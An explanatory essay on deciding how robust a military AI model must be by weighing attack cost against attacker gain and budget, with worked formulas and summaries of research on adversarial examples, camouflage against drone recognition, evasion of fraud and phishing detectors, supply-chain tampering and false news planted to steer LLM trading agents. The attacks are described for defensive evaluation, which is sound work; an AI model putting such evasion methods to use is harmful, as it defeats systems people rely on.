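# Comparing the cost of attacking a military AI model with what the attacker gains and can spend

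## Why attack cost is used to judge robustness

Armed forces use AI models to pick vehicles out of drone video, sort radar returns and rank reports for analysts. An adversary who suspects that such a model is in use has a reason to interfere with it. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers under attack. Nobody knows how to make a model that withstands every attack, so a military buyer has to decide how much robustness is enough. One approach, from the economics of security, is to accept a model if breaking it would cost an adversary more than they would gain from the attack or more than they can spend.

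### What it means to break a model

Suppose a reconnaissance drone carries a target-recognition model that marks military vehicles in each camera image. A truck crew covers its truck with boards and netting in a pattern that an engineer designed to defeat this kind of model. When the drone flies over, the model does not mark the truck. In security terms, the crew has broken the model because it deliberately caused an error it wanted, even though the software still runs and may still find every other truck in the district. Fog can cause the same miss, but an adversary can search for the conditions in which the model performs worst.

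An image of the disguised truck is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a slightly wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if it didn't start as an ordinary picture. The wider definition suits a battlefield, where the enemy arranges the scene in front of the camera and rarely starts from a finished image.

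The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this a very strong assumption, made mainly to test models against the worst case. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, or may develop the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Deep neural networks are vulnerable to both methods. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone with the model still in its memory gets much closer to being able to mount a white-box attack.

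Unless they are lucky, attackers may get little feedback from the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system "invisible" when its ordinary users may not know whether, when or why the model reacted, which is roughly the position of a truck crew with a drone overhead.

These issues arise for the buyer at the acceptance test, which a system must pass before delivery. Testing robustness requires an *acceptance threshold*, the measured level of robustness that the model must reach, and usually a *red team*, testers who attack the system on its owner's behalf to find out what makes it fail. Someone must also choose which measure of robustness the threshold uses.

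### Accuracy under a bounded change

The usual research measure is accuracy under a bounded change to the input. The tester takes a set of images, lets an attack program alter each of them within a fixed limit, and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the limit is

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where the double bars stand for some way of measuring the size of a change, and ε (epsilon) for the largest permitted change. The bars can mean the number of altered pixels, or the straight-line distance between the two images when one treats each as a long list of numbers, or the largest change to any single pixel. With the last of these and an ε of 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, no pixel may get more than 8 steps lighter or darker, and a person would hardly notice. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right, and 450 of the altered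 ones, has an accuracy of 90% and an accuracy under bounded change of 45%.

The measure is useful because other laboratories can repeat it and because it ranks models that face the same attack program. But a commander cannot tell from a result of 45% whether anyone would mount the attack.

Part of the problem is the test's limit on how much each pixel may change. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to do. Some must keep their changes undetectable to a human, while others may submit anything they like. In one of their cases, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter by cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen. Viewers put up with this because they can still watch the fight. The truck crew has much the same freedom, since nobody compares the disguised truck with a photograph of it undisguised, and the disguise only has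 to leave the truck able to do its job. Netting from a depot changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a bounded-change test does not include it. A model could therefore score 85% on the test and still be fooled by the netting.

A buyer who rejected the model because of its 45% figure might also be making a mistake, by rejecting it over an attack that no enemy would choose. To alter an image pixel by pixel, an attacker would need to be able to change the drone's video feed, and anyone who could do that could insert a picture of an empty field instead. Gilmer and colleagues treat an easier route of this kind as a sign that adversarial-example research may have missed something about the system's security.

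The percentage also omits the cost of the attack. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* that an attack program finds a working alteration in seconds, while training a model takes hours or days. Those seconds cover only computing time and assume the attacker already has what the program needs. If that includes a copy of the model, an intelligence service could take years to get one. And the percentage gives a missed bread lorry the same weight as a missed missile launcher.

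Experience in civilian security suggests that attackers consider the cost of an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and guesswork. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than the mathematical optimisation. These attackers are criminals seeking profit, though, and a state preparing for war may be more willing to work on the mathematics.

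### The break-even condition in words

*Attack cost* is everything an adversary must spend to break a model: money, skilled time, computing, access, intelligence and exposure. Exposure here means the risk of getting caught or of giving the method away. Attack cost consists of a *fixed cost*, spent once to develop the attack, and a *per-use cost*, spent each time the attack is used. *Expected gain* is what the adversary expects to win from the attack, after allowing for the chance that it fails. The *attacker's budget* is the most that a given adversary can spend on the attack. The *break-even condition* rules out an attack when its cost exceeds either the expected gain or the attacker's budget.

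A sensible adversary goes ahead with an attack only if it is both worth the cost and affordable, so the buyer needs only one of these conditions to fail. An attack can easily meet one and not the other. Suppose a pattern for hiding trucks costs $2 million to develop and $500 per truck to apply. A militia with $200,000 cannot afford it, however much hiding its one convoy is worth to it. A state can easily afford it, but if it has only ten trucks to hide, the pattern costs $200,500 per truck and the state may do better to buy more trucks. If it has ten thousand, the cost falls to $700 per truck.

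An attack costs less per target when the attacker can reuse it, which is easy to overlook when comparing cost with gain. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed rating software by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. By this measure, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided, as a footnote adds, that the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) then considered the case where many organisations install the same package and a thief uses a single flaw against several of them. An army that puts one recognition model on every drone in its fleet gives an enemy the same opportunity.

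The condition also assumes that the adversary weighs cost against reward. The dissertation *Modeling Rational Adversaries* defends this assumption for settings such as password authentication, where perfect security is out of reach. It argues that an attacker who wants to come out ahead will not launch an attack that costs more than its expected reward, so an imperfect system can still deter attacks. An attacker who miscalculates, or who wants prestige, may attack at a loss. Miscalculation is plausible because the attacker has to estimate the cost before attacking.

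### Ciphers and safes

People who protect secrets and valuables have long rated their defences by how much work it takes to get through them. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) defines the "work characteristic" of a cipher as the average work, measured for instance in man-hours, that an enemy needs to find the key after intercepting a given number of letters. A cipher is good enough in practice if that figure stays high enough to prevent the enemy from solving the message, or to delay the solution until the information is out of date. A military buyer might well accept delay alone for a recognition model that is regularly updated.

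The relevant figure is the work required by the easiest attack, and the defender may not know which attack that is. In Shannon's example, a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has so many possible keys that a machine testing a million every second would need trillions of years to try them all. Yet the cipher is easy to solve because some letters are more common than others, and counting them rules out most of the keys at once. Shannon notes that designers built many ciphers to resist all the known methods, but analysts then invented new methods that broke them.

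Everyone concerned with safes accepts that a burglar can open them. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, explains that safes differ in how long they take to open, what resources the burglar needs, and how much evidence the burglar leaves. The classes in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) have names such as TL-15 and TRTL-30. The letters show what the burglar is assumed to use (TL for tools, TRTL for torch and tools), and the number is how many minutes the safe should resist the attack.

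The US military already buys filing cabinets this way. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a Class 5 cabinet for classified papers resists

- 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry, which leaves no evidence at all;
- 30 man-minutes of covert entry, which leaves evidence that nobody would notice in normal use;
- 10 man-minutes of forced entry.

By these figures, a spy who does not mind being discovered gets in 120 times faster than one who does, which is a good reason to count exposure as part of the attack cost. The approval scheme is still in force. The DoD Lock Program's *What's New and Important* lists a notice on its standards dated 31 August 2026.

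According to Blaze, a burglar in the field will usually need longer than the rated time, because the testers work in a laboratory with the best commercial equipment. Even a container with a forced-entry rating of zero minutes may take an hour to force open. But the ratings are not true minimums, since somebody may invent a better tool after the test. Many formidable safes also have a weaker way in, a lock that a practised person can open by feel without leaving a mark.

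### From the spammer's costs to mathematical distance

Attack cost entered machine learning through work on spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and rewards, and listed camouflage against aerial surveillance among other contests of this kind. The filter adds up the evidence from a message's features, such as its words, and blocks the message if the total passes a limit. Each change to the message has a cost, so the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the limit, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. This comparison is the first half of the break-even condition, which tests whether the attack is worth its cost, but the game doesn't include a budget that limits what the spammer can spend.

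Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and gave their attacker only the ability to send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They defined the "minimal adversarial cost" of a filter as the cost of the cheapest message that gets past it, and wrote the cost of a message x as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

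Here xᵃ is the email the spammer would most like to send, the sum runs over the features of the message, and each weight aᵢ is the cost of changing one feature. Removing the product's name from a sales pitch hurts the pitch more than removing most other words, so it carries a larger weight. For linear filters with continuous features, a common family, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close as desired to the minimal cost with a manageable number of test messages. Keeping such a filter secret adds little to the cost of the attack unless test messages are expensive or risky to send.

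The formula is already a kind of distance from the ideal message, weighted by what each change costs the attacker. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) explicitly assumes that the attacker's cost function is a distance to the most desirable input. From 2013, researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool deep neural networks, which led to a large body of work on computer vision. That work kept the distance but stopped weighting changes by their cost to the attacker. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), calls the bounded change a "highly stylized" cost function. Vision researchers adopted it because setting a small enough bound, ε, was an easy way to get noise that people cannot see, and they chose particular distance measures largely by convention, without much analysis of threats. One can still read ε as an attacker's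 budget, but it is measured in pixel change, and the problem no longer includes the attacker's gain.

Two decades of this work have not produced a reliable defence. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and stronger attacks have then broken those defences. Apruzzese and colleagues hold that any attacker with sufficient resources can succeed, that security measures are meant to raise the attacker's cost, and that researchers should again include costs when they describe a threat.

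Meyers and colleagues compare the attacker's costs with the defender's. They call a model clearly broken if improving it costs more than finding an input that defeats it. Their comparison resembles what military planners call a *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount that one side must spend to cancel a unit of the other side's spending. If an attack takes seconds of computing and improving the model takes hours or days, the ratio is very poor for the defender. The ratio matters in a long contest, where each side keeps responding to the other, but it leaves out what the attacker stands to gain, so it cannot show whether a particular attack is worth mounting.

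## Writing the break-even condition as a formula

The break-even condition compares three quantities, which must all be in the same unit, usually money. Let C be the attack cost, V the expected gain and B the attacker's budget. Since the attack has to be both worth its cost and affordable, an adversary goes ahead only if C is no more than the smaller of V and B:

C ≤ min(V, B)

The buyer needs the opposite to hold for every adversary in scope. With a subscript i for each adversary, the condition for accepting the model is

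Cᵢ > min(Vᵢ, Bᵢ) for every i

C has a subscript too because the same attack costs some adversaries more than others. For example, one who has recovered the model from a crashed drone doesn't have to pay a spy to get it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly gives each type of attacker its own budget, and treats the defender's worst case as the best attack that budget allows.

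### Splitting cost and gain

C and V both depend on how many times the adversary uses the attack. Let F be the fixed cost, c the per-use cost and n the number of uses. Then

C = F + nc

Let p be the chance that a single use succeeds, and g the gain from one success. The expected gain is

V = npg

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | attack cost |
| F | fixed cost, paid once to develop the attack |
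| c | per-use cost |
| V | expected gain |
| n | number of uses |
| p | chance that one use succeeds |
| g | gain from one success |
| B | attacker's budget |

The attack breaks even when npg = F + nc. Solving for p gives the success rate below which the attack loses money:

p = (c + F/n) / g

In the earlier example of the pattern for hiding trucks, F is $2 million and c is $500. Suppose that hiding one truck is worth $2,000 to the enemy. A state with 10,000 trucks pays $700 per truck, so the attack is worth the cost if the pattern works on more than 35% of them. A state with 2,000 trucks pays $1,500 per truck and needs a success rate above 75%. If the pattern fools the model half the time, the model is good enough against the second state but not the first.

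Solving for n instead gives the number of uses at which the adversary recovers the fixed cost:

n = F / (pg − c)

This only makes sense if pg is larger than c. Otherwise every use loses money. With a success rate of 60%, each truck brings in $1,200 on average and leaves $700 after the cost of applying the pattern, so the enemy needs 2,858 trucks to break even. If a better model cuts the success rate to 30%, each truck leaves only $100 and the enemy needs 20,000 trucks, about seven times as many.

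With a budget of B, the adversary can afford at most (B − F)/c uses. An enemy with $3 million can develop the pattern and apply it to 2,000 trucks. At a 60% success rate, that brings in $2.4 million, so the attack isn't worth it, although it would be for a richer enemy with more trucks. The buyer therefore has to check the condition at every number of uses available to the adversary, because an attack that doesn't break even at n = 10 may do so at n = 5,000.

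Some attacks cost so little that only p matters. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes attacks on trading programs built on language models, in which the attacker posts a false news item to make the programs buy or sell. Writing the item with a language model costs less than a cent, and the attacker might make $10 from each program that reads it by trading ahead of its orders. The $10 is a guess, because the tests measured only the orders that the attack forced, about $16,000 worth per program. But with F and c both close to zero, almost any gain exceeds the cost and almost any attacker can afford the attack, so the owner has to make it fail nearly every time.

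### An attacker with a budget and an attacker who wants a profit

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) tested the two halves of the condition separately. They used tabular data, which consists of records with separate fields such as payment amount, card type and email domain. Each change to a field has a price in dollars, and an attack costs the sum of these prices. This is close to the weighted sum that Lowd and Meek used for spam.

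Their first attacker has a budget, ε, and will make any change from a record x to a record x′ that fits within it:

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here ε is an amount of money rather than a change in pixels. The second attacker has no fixed budget and wants a profit of at least τ (tau):

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the attacker cannot change the gain, the second condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ. This is again a budget, but it varies from record to record. If τ is zero, a fraudster will spend up to $2,000 to get a $2,000 payment through, and up to $20 for a $20 payment.

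An appendix describes an attacker with both limits, who seeks the largest profit within a fixed budget. For a single record, this attacker follows the min(V, B) rule. Preliminary experiments with this attacker gave almost the same results as those with an attacker limited only by a budget.

These attackers face easier conditions than those in the full formula. They pay no fixed cost, and they can submit as many trial records as they like and see the model's score for each. They therefore know an altered record works before they use it, so p is 1.

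Kireev and colleagues used three datasets: more than 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots; about 600,000 card payments, some fraudulent; and about 300,000 home loan applications. On each, they trained a logistic regression (a simple weighted sum of the fields), a set of decision trees, and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. Their attack program changes one field at a time, always making the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. Against TabNet, the program's attacks cost on average only 3% more than the cheapest possible attacks.

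The table gives the share of correctly classified records that the program managed to disguise, averaged over the three types of model.

| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Cost no more than gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 80.24% (at $1,000) | 85.35% (at $10,000) | 21.63% |
| Card payments | 45.32% (at $10) | 56.57% (at $30) | 56.22% |

On the Twitter data, most of the attacks possible on a $1,000 budget would have cost the attacker more than they gained. A test based only on the budget would have made the models seem nearly four times as vulnerable as they were to an attacker who wanted to break even. On the payments data, the profit condition made hardly any difference. The attacker could change the device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card for $20, and most payments were probably worth more than that.

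The 21.63% depends heavily on an assumption about value. Kireev and colleagues took an account's number of followers as the attacker's gain, which in effect values each follower at one dollar. If a follower were worth ten dollars to a propagandist, more of the attacks would be profitable. They based the costs on darknet prices where available and on plausible guesses elsewhere. For simplicity, they also avoided fields that depend on one another. *FraudBench* (2026), a later set of tests for fraud models, points out that altering a financial record in a way that breaks the relations between its fields makes it invalid, so an attack that ignores those relations may not be possible in practice.

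### What happens when the defender guesses wrong

The same researchers then tried to defend the models with *adversarial training*, in which they attack a model during its training and teach it the right answers to the altered records. They trained some models against the attacker with a fixed budget and others against the attacker who wants a profit. The second kind of training allows larger changes to more valuable records.

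They compared both with a simpler defence, which blanks out every field the attacker can change, so that nothing the attacker does can affect the model. On the Twitter data, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so they saw no need to test more sophisticated defences there. On payments, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on home loans it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, where random guessing scores about 50%.

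Training worked fairly well when the defender had guessed the attacker's budget correctly. Attackers with a fixed budget found profitable attacks only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. When the defender had guessed too low, for example by training against a budget of $10 when the attacker had $1,000, the attacker made a large profit.

Guessing the attacker's aim wrong could be worse. On the home-loan data, training against a fixed budget gave little protection from an attacker who wanted a profit, and that attacker made more money against the model trained for a $4,000 budget than against the undefended model. The gain in this dataset is the size of the loan, and the average successful attack on an undefended model made between $400,000 and $600,000. An attacker with that much to gain has good reason to spend far more than $4,000, which explains why the training gave little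 protection but not why it did harm. Perhaps it pushed the model towards fields that were expensive to change but still well worth changing for a large loan.

The opposite mistake did less damage. On both datasets, models trained against the profit-seeker also resisted the attacker with a fixed budget better than undefended models did. Kireev and colleagues recommend profit-based training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, because it did better than budget-based training against profit-seekers and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget. In their detailed results, however, budget-based training did better when the attacker's budget was small.

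They also found that training a home-loan model to stop only attacks that made more than $1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. A military buyer could similarly tolerate missing an occasional lorry and concentrate on stopping attacks that hide missile launchers.

Profit-based training became less predictable once the attacker could change the gain. In a further test on payments, the attacker could raise the amount of a payment by paying one dollar for each dollar added. The trained models still did better than undefended ones, but some that were expected to be weaker were stronger. The researchers suspect this happened because the training assumed a fixed gain.

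The defender has to estimate the attacker's aim, prices, budget and gains, which Kireev and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. A lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough, though, because a model that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands one who pays more. Similarly, a buyer can use upper bounds for V and B. But if the buyer uses cautious figures for all three, every model may fail.

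### Letting both sides choose

A fixed threshold leaves out what a defence costs its owner and how the attacker might respond to the owner's choices. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can include both.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, built a game in which the defender picks a model and the adversary picks an attack or stays out. They divide the adversary's costs into initial and ongoing costs, which correspond to F and c, and add a penalty for failure. If L is the loss from one failed use, a use of the attack earns on average

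pg − (1 − p)L − c

and is worth making only if

p > (c + L) / (g + L)

For the trucks, where c is $500 and g is $2,000, the attack needs a success rate above 25% when failure costs nothing. If each failure costs the enemy another $1,000, perhaps because it helps the other side recognise the pattern, the attack needs more than 50%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) likewise subtracts a cost from the attacker's reward if the defender detects the attack. A buyer who uses L should leave the same risk out of c to avoid counting it twice.

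F does not appear in this inequality because Samsinger and colleagues assume that the adversary pays the initial costs in any case, so they cannot affect the decision to attack. They admit that this is debatable. The assumption is wrong for an enemy who has not yet started work, but right for one who already has the attack. A buyer can therefore rely on a high fixed cost only if no enemy has already paid it. For example, a state that developed its truck pattern for the last war now pays only $500 per truck, and the success rate it needs falls from 35% to 25%, even though the model has not changed.

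In civilian settings, Samsinger and colleagues expect both the penalty and the ongoing costs to be tiny compared with the reward. The required success rate is then close to zero, so a rational adversary attacks whenever there is a slight chance of success. The defender must still decide whether responding is worthwhile, because every defence Samsinger and colleagues knew of made the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In one well-known case, adversarial training lowered an image model's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%.

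Suppose that a defence loses *a* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *r* points on attacked ones. It makes the model right more often overall only if the share of attacked inputs is greater than

a / (a + r)

With a loss of 8 points and a gain of 40, the break-even share is 8/48, or about 17%. Samsinger and colleagues calculated break-even shares of about 17% and 10% from two sets of published results. They conclude that if attackers can alter only 1% of the inputs, the owner should keep the undefended model and accept the attacks.

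That conclusion assumes that an error on an attacked input does the defender no more harm than any other error. If it does w times as much harm, the formula becomes a / (a + wr). With the same 8 and 40 points and a w of 10, the break-even share falls from 17% to 2%. An army that fears missing a hidden missile launcher more than it fears a false alarm would use a large w, and would defend its model even if a much smaller share of inputs were attacked.

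Sometimes neither side has a best choice that it can settle on. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes a simple game of this kind, in which attackers tamper with the data that a network of vehicles learns from. The attacker's reward is the chance of success. Say this is 0.6 without a defence and 0.2 with one, and attacking costs 0.3. Attacking is then worthwhile only if there is no defence. Defending also has a cost, so it is worthwhile only if there is an attack. If each side can guess what the other will do, the only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with suitable odds. Samsinger and colleagues found such an outcome in their own game but doubted that it mattered in practice, because a small shift by one side makes the other attack or defend every time.

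Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended the game to any number of attacks and defences in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, and used measured values in it. They tested three model designs, two training methods and several variations of four attacks, which gave 300 data points on accuracy, robustness and how much computing each side used. They also varied how much the adversary knew, from white-box to black-box.

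Cheap attacks that earlier researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice turned out to be reasonable choices. One example is a *universal perturbation*, a single alteration that works on many images, so the adversary can compute it once and reuse it. Another is an attack computed in only a few steps against a different model, in the hope that it carries over to the target. These attacks can be more profitable than stronger ones because they cost so little. A red team that tries only the strongest attack it can build may therefore miss the one an enemy would choose, so the buyer has to check the break-even condition for each attack separately.

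Merkle and colleagues also concluded that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its systems. Secrecy did little to protect the spam filters Lowd and Meek studied, but it should help an army more, because an enemy cannot easily run thousands of tests on the army's drones.

### Repairs, price floors and adaptation

The models so far treat the defended system as finished, although owners usually keep testing and repairing it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) includes this ongoing work in a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The owner first decides how much to spend on testing and repair, and the attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for a weakness. The attacker profits only if they find the weakness before the owner does, and only until the owner repairs the system.

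The attacker stays out if

m × μ ≥ v × s / k

where m is the rate at which the owner finds the weakness and μ (mu) is the rate at which the owner repairs the system after an attack. On the other side, v is what the weakness is worth to the attacker per day, k is the price of a unit of search effort, and s is how much that unit adds to the attacker's own rate of discovery.

Suppose a weakness is worth $1,000 a day, and $5,000 of effort adds 0.05 discoveries a day. The right-hand side is then 0.01. If the owner takes ten days on average to find the weakness and would need ten days to repair the system after an attack, both rates are 0.1 and the owner just deters the attacker. If the repair takes 20 days, the owner's testers have to find the weakness in five. Faster repair lowers g by shortening the time in which the attacker can profit. A buyer could require fast repair in a maintenance contract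 as well as testing the model at delivery.

Majumdar and Chavan also show that when testing is expensive compared with the losses it prevents, the owner does better to test less and accept some attacks rather than pay to deter them all. Another weakness of their model for military use is that repair depends on somebody noticing the attack. If a drone flies over a disguised truck and marks nothing, its owner has no reason to start a repair.

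Other recent work directly measures the effort an attack takes. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) looked for the least effort needed to get a fraudulent website past a detector. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, each with 30 features, and rated every change in units of effort. An attacker can make a one-unit change, such as installing a free security certificate, within a day. A four-unit change, such as building up real traffic, takes weeks.

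They trained four types of detector, with accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%, and the median cost of evasion was 2 units for all four. They also calculated the share of fraudulent sites that an attacker with a given budget could not disguise. In three of the configurations with all 30 features, this share was between 22% and 28% at a budget of 2 units, and 2% or 3% at a budget of 4. A curve of this share against budget is more useful to a buyer than a single pass mark, because the buyer can read off the result for each adversary's budget.

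Allagan and colleagues explain the identical medians with a *cost floor*. If an attacker can disguise half of the sites with one change at the lowest available price, the median cost of evasion cannot exceed that price, however sophisticated the detector. The mathematical argument nearly restates its own assumption, as they more or less acknowledge by calling the proof elementary. It is more interesting that cheap changes worked so often on all four detectors. Doubling the price of these changes doubled the median cost, but raising or lowering the price of expensive changes had no effect because attackers rarely needed them.

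The lesson probably carries over to target recognition. If netting over a truck hides most of what a camera can see, buying a better model for the same camera may not raise the attack cost much. Adding a radar or thermal sensor might, unless the netting defeats that sensor too. Allagan and colleagues found something similar when they used only eight features, mostly slow to change, and ruled out making those features look fully legitimate. Between 17% and 19% of the fraudulent sites were then impossible to disguise from three of the four detectors. For the rest, the median cost was still 2 units because a low-cost change to the security certificate worked.

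A measured cost also goes out of date. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models the arms race in computer security, with attackers investing in ways to defeat whatever the defender has deployed. If the defender is good at detection, they work on evasion. Each dollar of defence therefore buys less as attackers adapt, and AI speeds this up by making adaptation cheaper. The C in the formula is the cost on a particular date, so an AI model that meets the break-even condition at delivery may fail it two years later, even if the model hasn't changed.

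### Assumptions that fail outside fraud detection

Kireev and colleagues suggest that their approach could work wherever one can put a cost on the attacker's actions and some attacks are worth more than others. Their example is road-sign recognition, where misreading one type of sign may do far more harm than misreading another. But several assumptions that make the formula easy to use come from fraud detection, and they are doubtful on a battlefield.

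The record of a fraudulent payment shows its value, but estimating the value of a hidden missile launcher is a separate problem. Costs are also harder to add up. A fraudster who changes both the card and the email address pays for both, but paint and netting on a truck may each be useless alone and effective together, or one may make the other unnecessary.

The chance of success, p, is also no longer 1, as it was in Kireev's experiments. A truck crew gets little feedback from the drone, so the enemy has to guess p.

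Expected gain is an average, so it is most useful for describing attackers who do the same thing many times. A fraudster who tries thousands of payments will end up with something close to the expected profit. But a state might use its attack once, on the first night of a war, and accept a poor average return for a small chance of a decisive success. V is a bad guide to how such a state will behave, so the buyer can rely only on the budget half of the condition.

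An attacker may also gain just by making the defender's system less useful. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) describes a "suppressive adversary", whose reward is the gap between what a system could achieve and what it does achieve. For example, an enemy might fool a recognition model a few times in public, so that commanders stop trusting it and switch it off. The enemy gains a great deal even if it hides few trucks, so the value of those trucks is only a small part of V.

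Samsinger and colleagues' advice on when to leave a model undefended depends on the share of inputs that the attacker can alter, and in a war that share depends on which inputs are counted. Most images from a reconnaissance drone show fields and empty roads, so the enemy may have altered fewer than 1% of them, and under that advice the army would leave the model undefended. But if the enemy disguises all its vehicles, it has altered close to 100% of the images that show an enemy vehicle, which are the ones the army bought the model for.

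## Estimating what an attack costs

The break-even condition needs a figure for C, and nobody publishes a price list for attacks on military AI models. The buyer has to build up an estimate, starting from the harmful result. Suppose a drone flies over a missile launcher and does not report it. The buyer lists every way an adversary could bring this about, adds up the cost of each, and takes the lowest total. If route r has a fixed cost Fᵣ and a per-use cost cᵣ, the attack cost for n uses is

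C = the smallest value of Fᵣ + ncᵣ over all routes r

Costs add up within a route because the adversary has to complete every step, but the adversary needs only one route.

The costs of two attacks can be compared directly only if the attacks work equally often. If a trick for hiding a launcher from the model costs $400 per attempt and works one time in five, it costs an average of $2,000 per hidden launcher. A trick that costs $900 per attempt and works nine times in ten averages $1,000 per hidden launcher, so it is cheaper.

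### Listing the routes

The model is only one part of the system an adversary has to get past. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers of checks, which detect automated scripts, fake or stolen accounts, behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, and finally forbidden content. A spammer has to get through all four and usually can't tell which one caught them. Researchers typically attack only the content classifier, which accounts for only part of the spammer's costs.

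Other routes need no machine learning. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that someone who already has access to the computers will often find an ordinary cyberattack more practical than a mathematical one. They examine weaknesses in the trained model, the data, the software, the run-time environment and the hardware. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit. The standard installer preferred the public copy, which then sent usernames and system files to the attackers. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They exploited a file format that can run hidden code when somebody loads the model.

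For the missile launcher, a buyer's list might include

- covering it with a pattern designed to fool the model;
- covering it with ordinary netting, or parking it in a barn;
- jamming the drone's video link;
- tampering with the model or its training data at a supplier;
- bribing somebody who handles the drone's reports.

The buyer has to revisit this list after every improvement. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) points out that attackers who lose a preferred alternative will recalculate and may turn to attacks on the AI system that they had disregarded.

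A low-cost way to evade a model limits how much robustness is worth buying, as with the cheap changes that fooled every phishing detector. If the enemy can hide a parked truck under a roof for $900, a model that costs $5,000 per truck to fool is no better than one that costs $1,000, because the enemy will use the roof either way.

### Pricing a route

In the earlier example, the pattern for hiding trucks cost $2 million to develop and $500 per truck to apply. The table shows how those sums might arise. All the prices are invented.

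| Component | What the adversary pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled time | twelve engineers for six months | $900,000 |
| Computing | training stand-in models and designing the pattern | $50,000 |
| Data | aerial photographs of trucks, with labels | $250,000 |
| Intelligence | finding out what kind of model the drones carry | $500,000 |
| Access | field trials with a similar drone and camera | $300,000 |
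| Delivery | boards, netting and the crew's time | $500 per truck |
| Exposure | loss of the pattern if the other side notices it | depends on how long it lasts |

Researchers most often report an attack program's running time, which covers only part of the second row. Here computing is 2.5% of the fixed cost, so an estimate based on computing alone would be one-fortieth of that cost.

Some of the components can replace one another. An attacker who steals the training photographs doesn't need to collect any, and one who steals the model needs neither the photographs nor the stand-in models. The buyer should therefore estimate the cost of the cheapest combination that works, rather than adding up everything an attacker might buy.

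Exposure is harder to price because it isn't a direct expense, but it shortens the time an attack remains usable. In an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, the head of AI at Sophos bets that his company would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool. If the drones' owner notices the truck pattern after 1,000 trucks instead of 10,000, the fixed cost is spread over fewer trucks and the cost per truck rises from $700 to $2,500.

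The cheapest method also depends on how often the adversary plans to use it. Suppose that heavier ordinary camouflage works as well as the designed pattern and costs $50,000 for crew training plus $1,500 per truck. Ordinary camouflage is then cheaper for an army hiding fewer than 1,950 trucks. Above that number, the pattern is cheaper because its lower cost per truck makes up for the $2 million upfront cost. A small force and a large one may therefore attack the same model in different ways.

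### RAND's tests of simple and sophisticated attacks

The best-known attempt to compare such routes for military systems is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organisation RAND. The researchers imagined an army using AI to find a valuable enemy asset from aerial pictures, radar images and intercepted communications, and tested attacks on each of these sources.

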